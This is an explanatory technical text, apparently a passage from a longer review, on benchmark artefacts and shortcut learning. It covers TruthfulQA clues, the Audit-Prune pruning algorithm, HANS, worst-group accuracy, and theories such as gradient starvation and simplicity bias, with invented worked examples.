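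They also note that the classifier's 68.9% is higher than the best score on a public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026, which was 66.9%. As they partly acknowledge, the two scores aren't directly comparable. Unlike the leaderboard models, the classifier doesn't see the question, but it has trained on hundreds of labelled TruthfulQA pairs, from which it learns that true answers in this dataset tend to contain negation. A language model taking the test in the normal way gets no such training. The leaderboard score also isn't the highest that language models can reach, since it belongs to a model with only 8 billion parameters, and Namjoo and colleagues write that current models approach human performance on the revised test. The classifier's score is good evidence that the clues exist, but it doesn't show that language models rely on them.

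The same six features did even better on some of the 13 other benchmarks. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, the AUC was 0.973, largely because the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Other researchers had already reported this difference in length. HaluBench, a later test for detecting invented answers, took 10,000 of its 14,900 examples from HaluEval, and the classifier's AUC on those was 0.971. On MedHallu, a medical benchmark with machine-written false answers, the AUC was 0.821. Length alone gave 0.710, so the other features contributed too.

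Accuracy on OpenBookQA was high only because one label is much more common than the other, so Namjoo and colleagues rely mainly on AUC.

### How Audit-Prune removes pairs

Namjoo and colleagues then tried to repair TruthfulQA by deleting the pairs that contribute most to the pattern. Their algorithm, Audit-Prune, gives each pair i a score. Let xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ be the six feature values of its true and false answers, and σ the standard deviation of each feature over the pairs still in the dataset. The standardised gap between the two answers is

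Δzᵢ = (xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻) / σ

The average of these gaps over the whole dataset shows, for each feature f, whether true or false answers tend to have more of it. If β_f is the weight that the logistic regression gives the feature, the score is

bᵢ = Σ |β_f| · |Δzᵢ,f|

where the sum includes only the features whose gap in this pair has the same sign as the average gap. Suppose a true answer has two negation words and the false one has none. That adds to the pair's score, because true answers in TruthfulQA usually have more negation. If the false answer had the negation words instead, they would add nothing.

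The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with all 790 pairs and choose a maximum acceptable AUC. For the released dataset, it was 0.53.
2. Fit the logistic regression, measure its AUC by cross-validation and calculate every pair's score.
3. If the AUC is above the maximum, delete the pair with the highest score.
4. Recalculate the standard deviations, weights, gaps, scores and AUC without that pair, and keep deleting until the AUC is no higher than the maximum.
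5. Go through the deleted pairs in a fixed order, and restore any pair that can return without pushing the AUC above the maximum.
6. Repeat the fifth step until a full pass restores nothing.

On TruthfulQA, the algorithm deleted 403 pairs and then restored 89, which left 476. The classifier's accuracy on these was 52.2% and its AUC was 0.528, barely distinguishable from chance (p = 0.048). Recalculating the scores after each deletion is important. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs only once and deleted them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.58. They also tried AFLite, an earlier method that deletes the examples a group of classifiers can most easily predict from a language model's representation of the text. With 476 pairs left, the AUC on the six features was still 0.603.

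The algorithm chose the pairs to achieve a low AUC, so the low AUC is not independent evidence that the repair worked. For a better test, Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models, using either the full TruthfulQA or the 476 pairs. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the negation, hedging and length typical of true ones. Training on the 476 pairs instead of the full set raised accuracy significantly for five of the nine models. For Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy rose from 27% to 45%, still below chance. On 131 other new pairs with naturally worded answers, accuracy didn't change significantly for any of the nine. These results show that the repaired set is better for training a truth classifier, but they don't directly show that it is a better test of a language model.

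The repair also changes what the benchmark covers. Only 6 of 22 questions about superstitions and 1 of 10 about politics remain, compared with 78 of 100 in the general misconceptions category. The repair probably removed so many superstition questions because the true answer to them is often that nothing happens. Fourteen open models ranked in a similar order on the 476 pairs and on the full set (a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 means the same order), though only 8% of random subsets of that size agreed less well. The smaller set is a reasonable choice for someone who mainly wants to compare models, but a poor one for measuring how models handle superstitions.

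### Does a high score mean the test is flawed?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that it often doesn't. They tested twelve language models on 1,000 items each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a school science test, both with the question and with only the answer options. With only the options, all the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

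To find out how models choose an answer without seeing the question, researchers read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote before answering ARC items. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But the models also recalled facts, ruled out options that were false whatever the question was, and tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if it then chose the right option, but only 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. For MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

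A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked, among other things, that the explanations mention clues they had planted, and they treat the explanations as soft evidence. They also can't rule out that a model remembered the question from its training data, although no guess matched the original question word for word. The study gives convincing evidence that a high score can come from a more capable strategy than using a surface clue, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

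One example shows how to fix a question with a surface clue. The question asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle, which was wrong.

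*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an automatic check. Three strong language models see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question. Another model judges whether the guessed question matches the original. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose correctly and the guess doesn't match. On TruthfulQA, the models chose correctly 83% of the time without the question (Chandak and colleagues report the same figure from a different experiment), but only 6% of items counted as having shortcuts. The share was 31% on HellaSwag and 34% on its corrected version, GoldenSwag. Removing the flagged items didn't change the ranking of ten models.

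The 6% probably underestimates how many TruthfulQA items contain surface clues. BenchMarker also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, so some correct guesses may have come from memory. BenchMarker wouldn't count a pair whose answers give away the question, even if the true answer contains a negation that Namjoo and colleagues' classifier could exploit. The judging model agreed with people on 82% of a validation sample, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut".

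Medical questions are harder to guess from their options. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, showed twelve models only the options of 2,576 medical exam questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. The best model reconstructed 26.8%. Nananukul and Kejriwal interpret this as a rough sign of memorisation, but a model could also infer a question from distinctive options. When answering the multiple-choice questions, the models were on average 7.4 points more accurate on those they could reconstruct. However, easier questions may also be easier to reconstruct, and most correct answers were to questions that the model couldn't reconstruct.

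The same study removed the options and kept the questions, which cut average accuracy from 82.3% to 50.9%. This drop shows how much the options help, but not that they contain artefacts, because recognising a diagnosis in a list is easier than producing it from memory, even if the list contains no artefacts. The study didn't test whether models could choose the right option without the question.

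Chandak and colleagues would consider the drop a problem whatever its cause. They want to measure whether a model can produce a correct answer, and any help from the options makes that harder, even if the model uses it cleverly. They propose having the model answer without options and a second model compare its answer with the correct one. On a set of mathematics problems, this method agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based check of the answers (0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while multiple-choice results agreed poorly (0.26). Guessing the question from the options is a real skill, but it is of little use to someone who asks a chatbot an open question, so whether it counts as cheating depends on what the test is for.

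Another objection is that models given the full input may not use the clues at all. Srikanth and Rudinger compare a model to a person who learns a task from examples with giveaway clues. The person has to rely on the clues if part of each example is hidden, but may learn to do the task properly if everything is visible. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that researchers usually check whether a model uses a clue by testing it on new examples that break the link between the clue and the label.

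A small gap between partial-input and full-input scores is still concerning. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found that three of the models they tested on SuperGPQA scored only slightly higher with the question than without it when answering immediately. The gap grew noticeably when the models reasoned first.

### Does a low score clear the dataset?

A low score means only that one model could not predict the label well from one part of the input. Namjoo and colleagues' six features reached an AUC of just 0.591 on SNLI. Hypothesis-only models do much better on that dataset because they can also use words like "sleeping" and "animal".

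Even a perfect hypothesis-only model can miss an artefact. Feng and colleagues prove this with a toy dataset, in which they add one code letter to each premise and another to each hypothesis:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

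Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither letter alone gives any information about the label, but the two together determine it. A model given both sentences could get every answer right from the letters, without understanding either sentence. The premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines would not detect this, because each is given only one of the letters.

They found a milder version of this in SNLI. A BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the first model got wrong. For instance, the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" looked like an entailment by itself, but with the word "camera" added, the model correctly predicted a contradiction. Similar training examples had children smiling at a camera.

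Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because the extra noun seems useless to people. That is debatable, since someone who knows that the premises describe photographs might also guess that a child near a camera is smiling. Still, the example shows that a clue can depend on both parts of the input, so testing either part alone would miss it.

Dataset builders can achieve only a limited amount by filtering out examples that partial-input models get right. SWAG, a test of how everyday situations continue, has wrong answers chosen to fool a group of these models and other simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model that reads the full input, then solved it easily. Feng and colleagues suggest that such filtering can produce data just difficult enough to defeat the classifiers used for it. Namjoo and colleagues similarly warn that a classifier with richer features, or one that also reads the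 question, might still find clues in their 476 pairs.

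## Why can a model exploit an artefact and still score well on its test set?

A random split puts the same artefacts in the training and test data. If 80% of the examples with some feature in the whole collection have label 1, about 80% of those in the test set will too. A model that has learned this correlation will therefore usually predict correctly when it uses it on the test set, which raises its score. A larger test set made the same way only measures the same inflated score more precisely.

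### An invented test set of 1,000 items

Suppose a test set has two labels and a surface feature that is irrelevant to the task, such as a particular word. The table splits the items into four groups by feature and label. The last two columns show the same model on a second test set where the correlation between feature and label is reversed, assuming that the model's error rate within each group stays the same.

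| Group | Items | Errors | Accuracy | Items after reversal | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present, label 1 | 320 | 5 | 98.4% | 80 | 1.25 |
| Feature present, label 0 | 80 | 32 | 60% | 320 | 128 |
| Feature absent, label 1 | 180 | 36 | 80% | 420 | 84 |
| Feature absent, label 0 | 420 | 21 | 95% | 180 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 94 | 90.6% | 1,000 | 222.25 |

The model's accuracy is 90.6% on the first test set and 77.8% on the second. Both sets have 500 items with each label and 400 with the feature, so only the pairing of feature and label has changed. A rule that predicts label 1 when the feature is present, and label 0 otherwise, scores 74% on the first set and 26% on the second. The model clearly does more than follow this rule, but it does much worse on items where the rule is wrong. Those items might just be harder, and ruling that out takes further tests on the errors.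 *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, tests classifiers the same way, by reversing the link between background and class.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst, here 60%. The overall score hides it because that score is an average weighted by group size. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write this as

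R(h) = Σ π_G · R_G(h)

where R_G(h) is the average loss of model h on group G, and π_G is that group's share of the data. If the loss simply counts errors, the invented model's total is 0.005 + 0.032 + 0.036 + 0.021 = 0.094. The worst group contributes only 0.032 of this. Even if the model got all 80 of its items wrong, overall accuracy would still be 85.8%.

A second model that is right for 85% of the items in every group scores 85% on both test sets, and its worst-group accuracy is 85%, compared with 60% for the first model. A developer who chose between them using only the first test set would still pick the model that relies on the feature.

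To measure worst-group accuracy, someone has to know which feature to group by. The worst group is also often small, so the estimate is imprecise. With 80 items, the standard error of the 60% figure is about 5.5 percentage points.

Real gaps can be larger than the one in the invented example. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell blond from dark hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It was right 94.6% of the time on average but 40.4% of the time for blond men, who make up 0.85% of the training data. In *UNMASK*, comments were divided into 16 groups by their label and the identity they mentioned. A BERT model trained to detect toxic comments was right 92.6% of the time on average but 59.0% of the time in the group where it did worst.

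Other gaps are small. Gourabathina and colleagues report 95.1% on average and 93.3% for the worst group in a registry of heart patients, and 80.0% and 72.1% in a set of intensive-care records. They group patients by age, gender and race, and some groups have few patients, so even these gaps may not come from a shortcut.

Testing on a different dataset is a stricter check because artefacts are partly specific to each dataset. *idSCD* (Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues, 2026) reports that the links a text classifier had learned between keywords and classes often revealed whether it had trained on a given dataset. If several datasets exist for a task, a researcher can hold out a whole dataset instead of random examples.

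### A test set that breaks the overlap rule

The HANS test set serves the same purpose for a real dataset as the reversed table does for the invented one. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models predict entailment whenever the hypothesis is made up of words from the premise. This rule gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The actor paid the judge". It gives the wrong answer for the same hypothesis when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge".

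They also tested two narrower versions of the rule. Under the first, a premise entails any hypothesis that is an unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail "The actor danced". Under the second, a premise entails any complete clause or phrase within it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail "The artist slept".

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested the rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up only of the premise's words. Among MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs, it found 2,158 that support the rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. A test set of 10,000 pairs with the same proportions would contain only about seven that contradict it, and a model could get all seven wrong and lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The contradicting pairs in the training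 data may not teach a model much either. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could handle them by learning a second crude rule about negation.

HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs generated from 30 templates. Every pair fits the overlap rule or one of its narrower versions, but only half are entailments, so overlap gives no information about the label. McCoy and colleagues used plausible sentences and chose verbs that appear at least 50 times in MultiNLI in the required constructions. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The last three columns of the table cover pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer.

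| Model | MultiNLI test set | HANS, entailed | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: run of words | Not entailed: clause or phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads words in order) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses sentence structure) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT averaged about 55% over all of HANS, close to chance, mostly because it answered "entailment" almost every time. In the 2026 baselines in *UNMASK*, BERT scored similarly, at about 52%, while RoBERTa reached 74.5%. On SNLI, the same two models were only about four points apart, at 80.1% and 84.3%.

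The pairs that break the rule don't seem to be inherently harder. Crowd workers were right on 77% of them and 75% of the entailed pairs, and three linguists averaged 97% overall. BERT also seems to have been able to distinguish subjects from objects, since earlier research had found that it did so well enough to make verbs agree. Yet it scored 0% on pairs that swap the two, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

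McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs built from the same templates to the training data. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to nearly 100%, while its MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. The two models therefore scored almost the same on the ordinary test set, although one failed almost every counter-evidence example and the other passed nearly all of them.

The retrained model hadn't necessarily learned to reason correctly. When McCoy and colleagues left entailed passive sentences out of the added training pairs, BERT scored 0% on that type of sentence in HANS. The added data still contained non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned to treat passives in general as non-entailments.

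### How learning a cue slows down learning the task

People can miss a shortcut that also works on the test set, because the model still scores well. A model can learn a shortcut even when the core feature is available, partly because examples have less influence on training once the model classifies them confidently.

Let the label y be −1 or +1, and let f(x) be the model's output for input x. The margin m = y·f(x) is positive if the model is right and grows with its confidence. The usual loss for such a task is

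ℓ = log(1 + e^(−m))

Training changes the parameters in proportion to the slope of the loss, called the gradient. The slope with respect to the margin has the size

sigmoid(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m)

This is 0.5 at the start of training, when m is about 0. It falls to 0.12 at m = 2 and 0.018 at m = 4, where a confidently classified example counts about 1/28 as much as it did at first.

Take an invented training set of 1,000 examples with a core feature c and a cue s, each either −1 or +1. The core feature always equals the label, and the cue equals it in 990 examples. The model is f(x) = w_c·c + w_s·s. The total push on the core weight w_c is the sum of sigmoid(−m) over all the examples, which is 500 at the start. If the model learns the cue first, reaching w_s = 4 while w_c is still 0, the push becomes

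990 × 0.018 + 10 × 0.982 ≈ 28

The model now learns the core feature about 18 times more slowly, although it is the better predictor. More than a third of the remaining training signal comes from the ten exceptions.

The effect is much weaker when the cue often fails. In the invented test set, the cue gives the wrong label for 26% of items. With those proportions, the push would fall only from 500 to about 380, because a model can't become very confident from the cue alone. This arithmetic also doesn't explain why a model would learn the cue first, since both weights in this toy model would start growing at nearly the same rate.

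The name "gradient starvation" comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analyses data where one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only some of them. The frequent feature slows down learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues give a more general definition based on a feature's strength, s, and the trained model's response to it, z*. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger weakens the response to feature 2:

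dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

They prove that this happens if feature 1 is stronger than feature 2 and the two are slightly coupled, meaning that some examples contain both. The proof covers tasks with two labels and networks so wide that their output is close to a linear function of their parameters.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can fit the book perfectly by following the arrows, so it doesn't need to learn chess. In their view, the harm comes from failing to learn chess as well, not from learning the arrows.

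One experiment used coloured images of handwritten digits, and the task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in the two parts of the training data but only 10% of the time in the test data. An ordinary network was right 91.1% of the time in training and 23.7% in testing. A second network, trained with a penalty on large outputs to keep it from becoming too confident, scored 70.0% in training and 68.4% in testing. On images with colour but no digit, both networks scored 9.4%, so both had learned the colour rule. The penalised network had apparently also learned the digit shapes well enough for them to outweigh colour.

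This result supports the chess-book argument but has two weaknesses. Pezeshki and colleagues chose the training settings using the test data, as is usual for this task. They also gave a quarter of the images the wrong label, so predictions based on shape could be right at most 75% of the time. Colour was therefore the better predictor in training, and a model would probably rely on it even without starvation.

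### Why simple features come first

A model may learn the cue first because it is simpler. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. The boundary needs one piece if negative values always mean one label and positive values the other, and four if the labels alternate across five bands of values.

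In one experiment, networks were trained on data with one simple feature and many complex, five-band features, each of which was enough to predict every label. Shuffling a feature's values among the test examples shows whether a network uses that feature. Shuffling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex features, because they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing.

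In a version with images, each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and a car or truck at the bottom. Four standard image networks learned only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for a network with one layer of k hidden units. Its inputs are one simple feature, one three-band feature and d − 2 columns of noise. Early in training, the weights are approximately

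simple feature: |w| ≈ 2/√k

three-band feature: |w| = O( 1 / (√(dk) · log d) )

O(…) means "at most a constant times". The weight on the simple feature is larger by a factor that grows roughly with √d, and the weight on the three-band feature has hardly changed from its starting value.

In one experiment, the simple feature alone could predict only 95% of the labels, while each of the complex features could still predict all of them. The networks nevertheless relied only on the simple feature, and their test accuracy was about 95%. A developer who didn't know that 100% was possible would have seen nothing wrong. Training accuracy was 98–100%, so the networks must have memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature couldn't classify.

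Such experiments mostly use artificial or partly artificial data because features have no general definition, as *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out. It isn't obvious how many straight pieces a network needs to recognise negation or an X-ray token, so it is hard to predict from the theory which artefacts a model will learn from real data.

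### Memorising the exceptions

A network with enough parameters can memorise the ten exceptions in the invented training set and keep using the cue for everything else, instead of learning from them that the cue isn't enough. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) studies this possibility in overparameterised models, which have more parameters than they need to fit every training example.

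They measured worst-group error, the highest error rate in any group g:

max over g of P(model is wrong | group g)

To give the small groups more influence, they divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training data. With this correction, the smallest network they trained on CelebA had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. For networks large enough to fit every training example, worst-group error was above 60%, even though average error had improved. On Waterbirds, an image dataset that links water birds to watery backgrounds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, and the best large model had one of 42.4%.

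These experiments show that giving more weight to the rare examples, a common remedy, stops working once a model can memorise those examples. They don't show that small models avoid shortcuts, because worst-group error was high at every model size without this reweighting.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by counting how many examples a model has to memorise under each strategy. In the invented training set, a model that follows the cue has to memorise ten examples. If the core feature were too noisy to determine the label for 5% of the examples, a model that followed it would have to memorise 50. A training method that favours less memorisation will therefore produce a model that follows the cue.

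They make this precise for a linear model with many extra noise inputs, which it can use to memorise individual examples. Among all the models that fit the training data, training selects the one with the smallest weights. If n is the number of training examples, n_min the number of exceptions and σ² the size of the noise inputs, then

some model using only the cue: ‖w‖² ≤ γ₁² + γ₂ · n_min/σ²

every model using only the core feature: ‖w‖² ≥ γ₃ · n/σ²

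where the γs are constants. When the exceptions are a small enough share of the data, using the cue takes smaller weights. Sagawa and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large model then gets at least two-thirds of its worst group wrong, while a model without noise inputs can get less than a quarter wrong. The proof applies only if at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, but their simulations show the same pattern with 10%.

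The simulations also support the counting argument more directly. When exceptions were as common as other examples, larger models did better on the worst group. The same happened on CelebA when Sagawa and colleagues discarded examples until all four groups were the same size. Although this left only 3.4% of the training data, a large network trained on it had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on everything.

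### How predictive a feature is and how easy it is to extract

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties that "strength" and "simplicity" tend to mix. A feature's predictivity is the probability that it points to the correct label. For a feature z that is usually positive for label +1 and negative for label −1, it is

ρ = P( y = sign(z) )

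A feature's availability is how easily a model can extract it. Making the feature's signal larger in the input increases availability, while requiring extra nonlinear steps to extract the feature reduces it.

Some reliance on a second feature can be correct, because it may add information. They therefore compare each trained model with the best possible classifier for the data:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the best classifier

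A network relies on a shortcut feature to the extent that its answers agree with that feature more than with the core feature. When both features predicted the correct answer 90% of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. If the shortcut was available enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its signal was 64 times as large as the core feature's, deeper networks were more biased towards it. In images, a network relied more on the colour of a large circle than on the more predictive colour of a smaller square. This may help explain why image models rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of the picture than the object does.

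Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, ran a similar comparison on real text. For tasks where a model has to find the answer in a passage, they considered three shortcuts:

- looking in the first sentence
- looking in the sentence that best matches the question's wording
- picking the only name or number of the right type

After training on questions where all three shortcuts work, BERT and RoBERTa were tested on questions where only one does. Both models did best where only the first-sentence shortcut worked.

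They also measured how easy each shortcut is to learn by training a model on growing portions of the data and adding up its errors on each next portion:

L = Σ −log₂ p(correct answer | input)

Here p comes from the model trained on the earlier portions, and a smaller L means that the data are easier to learn. On the Natural Questions dataset, L for BERT was 6.3 thousand bits when only the first-sentence shortcut worked, and about 12 thousand when only one of the other shortcuts worked. L didn't always match the models' preferences. On another dataset, SQuAD, RoBERTa had a lower L for the word-matching shortcut but still preferred the first-sentence one.

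Shinoda and colleagues found that preventing reliance on the easiest shortcuts took the smallest share of counter-evidence examples. Perhaps a model that quickly becomes confident in a shortcut makes large errors on the exceptions, which then strongly influence training. For the harder shortcuts, changing the share of such examples wasn't enough to prevent reliance.

### Where the explanations conflict

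Sagawa and colleagues' proof relies on their linear model reaching the largest possible margin between the classes. Shah and colleagues found almost the opposite in neural networks, which learned a boundary very close to the data even though using all the features would have given a much larger margin. Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that both could be true because a boundary can have a large margin in the network's internal representation and a small one in the original input.

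Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margins can't be the whole explanation. They split a network's output into components that it learns at different speeds. After training time t, the remaining error in component i is proportional to

e^(−ηλᵢt)

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is larger for components that match large clusters of training examples. If most examples have the cue, the network learns the components based on it first.

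These components also keep more influence after training has finished. In a linear model whose clusters point in unrelated directions, the weight on cluster k has the size

|w_k| = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, μ_k its centre and σ² the average spread within clusters. With ‖μ_k‖ = 1 and σ² = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47, and one with 5% gets 0.09. If the spread is almost zero, both weights are close to 1.

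This formula assumes squared-error loss, whereas Pezeshki and colleagues' account depends on logarithmic loss. Lim and colleagues also show that the shortcut can still dominate under the output penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues propose. The penalty did raise worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%, so confidence probably matters, but it isn't the only cause.

Lim and colleagues' formula seems to contradict the results of Hermann and colleagues, who found little shortcut bias in linear models and proved that linear networks have none. However, the proof assumes very little spread within each class, and in that case the formula also gives large and small clusters almost the same weight. The studies also differ in that Hermann and colleagues change the size of the signal, whereas Lim and colleagues change the number of examples.

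The results on question answering fit the simplest versions of these theories less well. Shah and colleagues' networks used one feature and ignored the rest, but BERT and RoBERTa learned a mixture of shortcuts. On multiple-choice questions, the models first relied on word overlap with the passage and later relied more on a single word correlated with the correct option. This reversal shouldn't have happened if the first feature a model learned always prevented it from learning others.

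### Do larger or better-pretrained models rely on artefacts less?

Experiments by Sagawa and colleagues and by Sreekumar and Boddeti show that the effect of model size depends on the data. Larger models are most at risk of exploiting an artefact when the core feature is noisy and few training examples break the spurious correlation.

The evidence on pretraining, the training on large amounts of text before a model learns a task, is also mixed. Shinoda and colleagues note that BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture, so differences between them mostly reflect pretraining. RoBERTa did better than BERT on questions where none of the three shortcuts worked, and in *UNMASK* it beat BERT on HANS by about 22 points. But on toxic comments, RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, about three points below BERT's. *UNMASK* concludes that stronger pretraining can help a model overcome the overlap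 rule without helping it separate identity terms from toxicity.

That difference makes sense if pretraining mainly makes core features easier to extract. A model that already represents who did what to whom can rely less on counting shared words. General knowledge of language helps less with a correlation between identity terms and toxicity, which may also exist in the pretraining text.

These experiments use models from 2018 and 2019, which are far smaller than current language models, so they can't show whether scale helps today. A more capable model may be better at the task itself, but it can also extract more from incomplete input, as GPT-5 did when given only the answer options.

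## What do a model's errors reveal about a suspected feature?

A model that relies on a surface feature should tend to predict the label that usually goes with that feature, even for items that have a different label. Such items are called counter-evidence examples, and the model's errors on them can support or weaken the suspicion that it relies on a particular feature. The analysis needs only the model's predictions on labelled data. However, the most obvious calculation, comparing error rates with and without the feature, can miss heavy reliance completely.

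### The calculation step by step

Take the invented test set of 1,000 items from the previous section. Of the 400 items with the feature, 320 have label 1 and 80 have label 0, and the model gets 5 and 32 of them wrong. Of the 600 items without it, 180 have label 1 and 420 have label 0, with 36 and 21 errors. The procedure is:

1. Write the feature as a rule that a program can apply, and compute it for every held-out item, including those the model got right.
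2. Compare how often the gold label is 1 with and without the feature.
3. Compare how often the model predicts 1.
4. Compare how often the model is wrong.
5. Repeat the fourth step separately for each gold label.
6. Test whether the differences within each label could be chance.
7. Correct for the number of features and labels tried.

| Share of items | With the feature | Without it | Difference in points |
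|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label is 1 | 80% | 30% | +50 |
| Model predicts 1 | 86.75% | 27.5% | +59.25 |
| Model is wrong | 9.25% | 9.5% | −0.25 |
| Model is wrong, gold label 0 | 40% | 5% | +35 |
| Model is wrong, gold label 1 | 1.6% | 20% | −18.4 |

The predictions follow the feature more closely than the gold labels do, which is a first hint that the model relies on it. The overall error rate is almost the same with and without the feature, and errors have a correlation of −0.004 with it, so the problem shows only when the errors are split by label. Among items with label 0, the model wrongly predicts label 1 for 40% of those with the feature and 5% of those without it.

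The first step guards against the common mistake of reading a sample of errors and looking for a pattern. In *Errudite*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) surveyed ten papers that did this. Each examined 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the total. The error categories were also vague. When several researchers tried to reproduce one published category from its description, their versions covered between 13.8% and 45.2% of all errors.

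Reading only errors also hides how often the model succeeds on similar items. Four of the ten participants in Wu and colleagues' user study suspected that BiDAF, a model that finds answers in a passage, was easily distracted by other names or numbers of the right type. It had made 192 errors that fitted this description. But it gave the exact answer to 79% of questions whose passage contained such a distractor, compared with 80% of all questions whose answer was a name, number or similar item. Distractors did seem to cause some of the individual errors, because BiDAF's answer became correct in 48% of the 192 cases when the researchers replaced the wrong answer with a meaningless symbol. (The edit also removes the model's preferred answer, so some of these corrections might have happened anyway.)

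The last step is the same as for correlations with the label. Testing ten features with two labels each means correcting for 20 tests, and it again helps to choose the features on one part of the data and test them on another.

### Why the overall error rate can hide reliance

The feature misleads the model on the 80 items where it points to the wrong label, but helps on the 320 where it points to the right one. The overall error rate averages the two effects:

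with the feature: 0.8 × 1.56% + 0.2 × 40% ≈ 9.25%

without the feature: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5% = 9.5%

With other numbers, the overall rate could rise or fall. A rule that uses only the feature is wrong for 20% of the items with it and 30% of those without it, so the feature would even seem to reduce errors.

For logistic regression, a related cancellation is guaranteed. The model gives each item i a probability pᵢ that its label yᵢ is 1, and the difference pᵢ − yᵢ is the item's residual. As *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) explains, the fitted model satisfies

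Σ xᵢⱼ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0 for every feature j

If feature j is 1 when present and 0 when absent, only the items that have it contribute to the sum, so their residuals add up to zero. If the sum were positive, lowering the feature's weight would reduce the loss, so the model would not be at its best fit. The model's intercept, a constant it adds for every item, works like a feature that is always 1, so the residuals of all items also add up to zero. The residuals of the items without the feature must then add up to zero as well. The average residual is therefore zero in both groups, however large the feature's weight is.

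Suppose someone fits a logistic regression to the invented labels using only the feature. It gives every item with the feature a probability of 0.8 and every other item 0.3. Among the items with the feature, the residuals are

80 × 0.8 + 320 × (−0.2) = 64 − 64 = 0

This model relies on the feature for every prediction, but its residuals are uncorrelated with the feature. Splitting the residuals by label shows the dependence again. Among items with label 0, the average residual is 0.8 for those with the feature and 0.3 for those without it.

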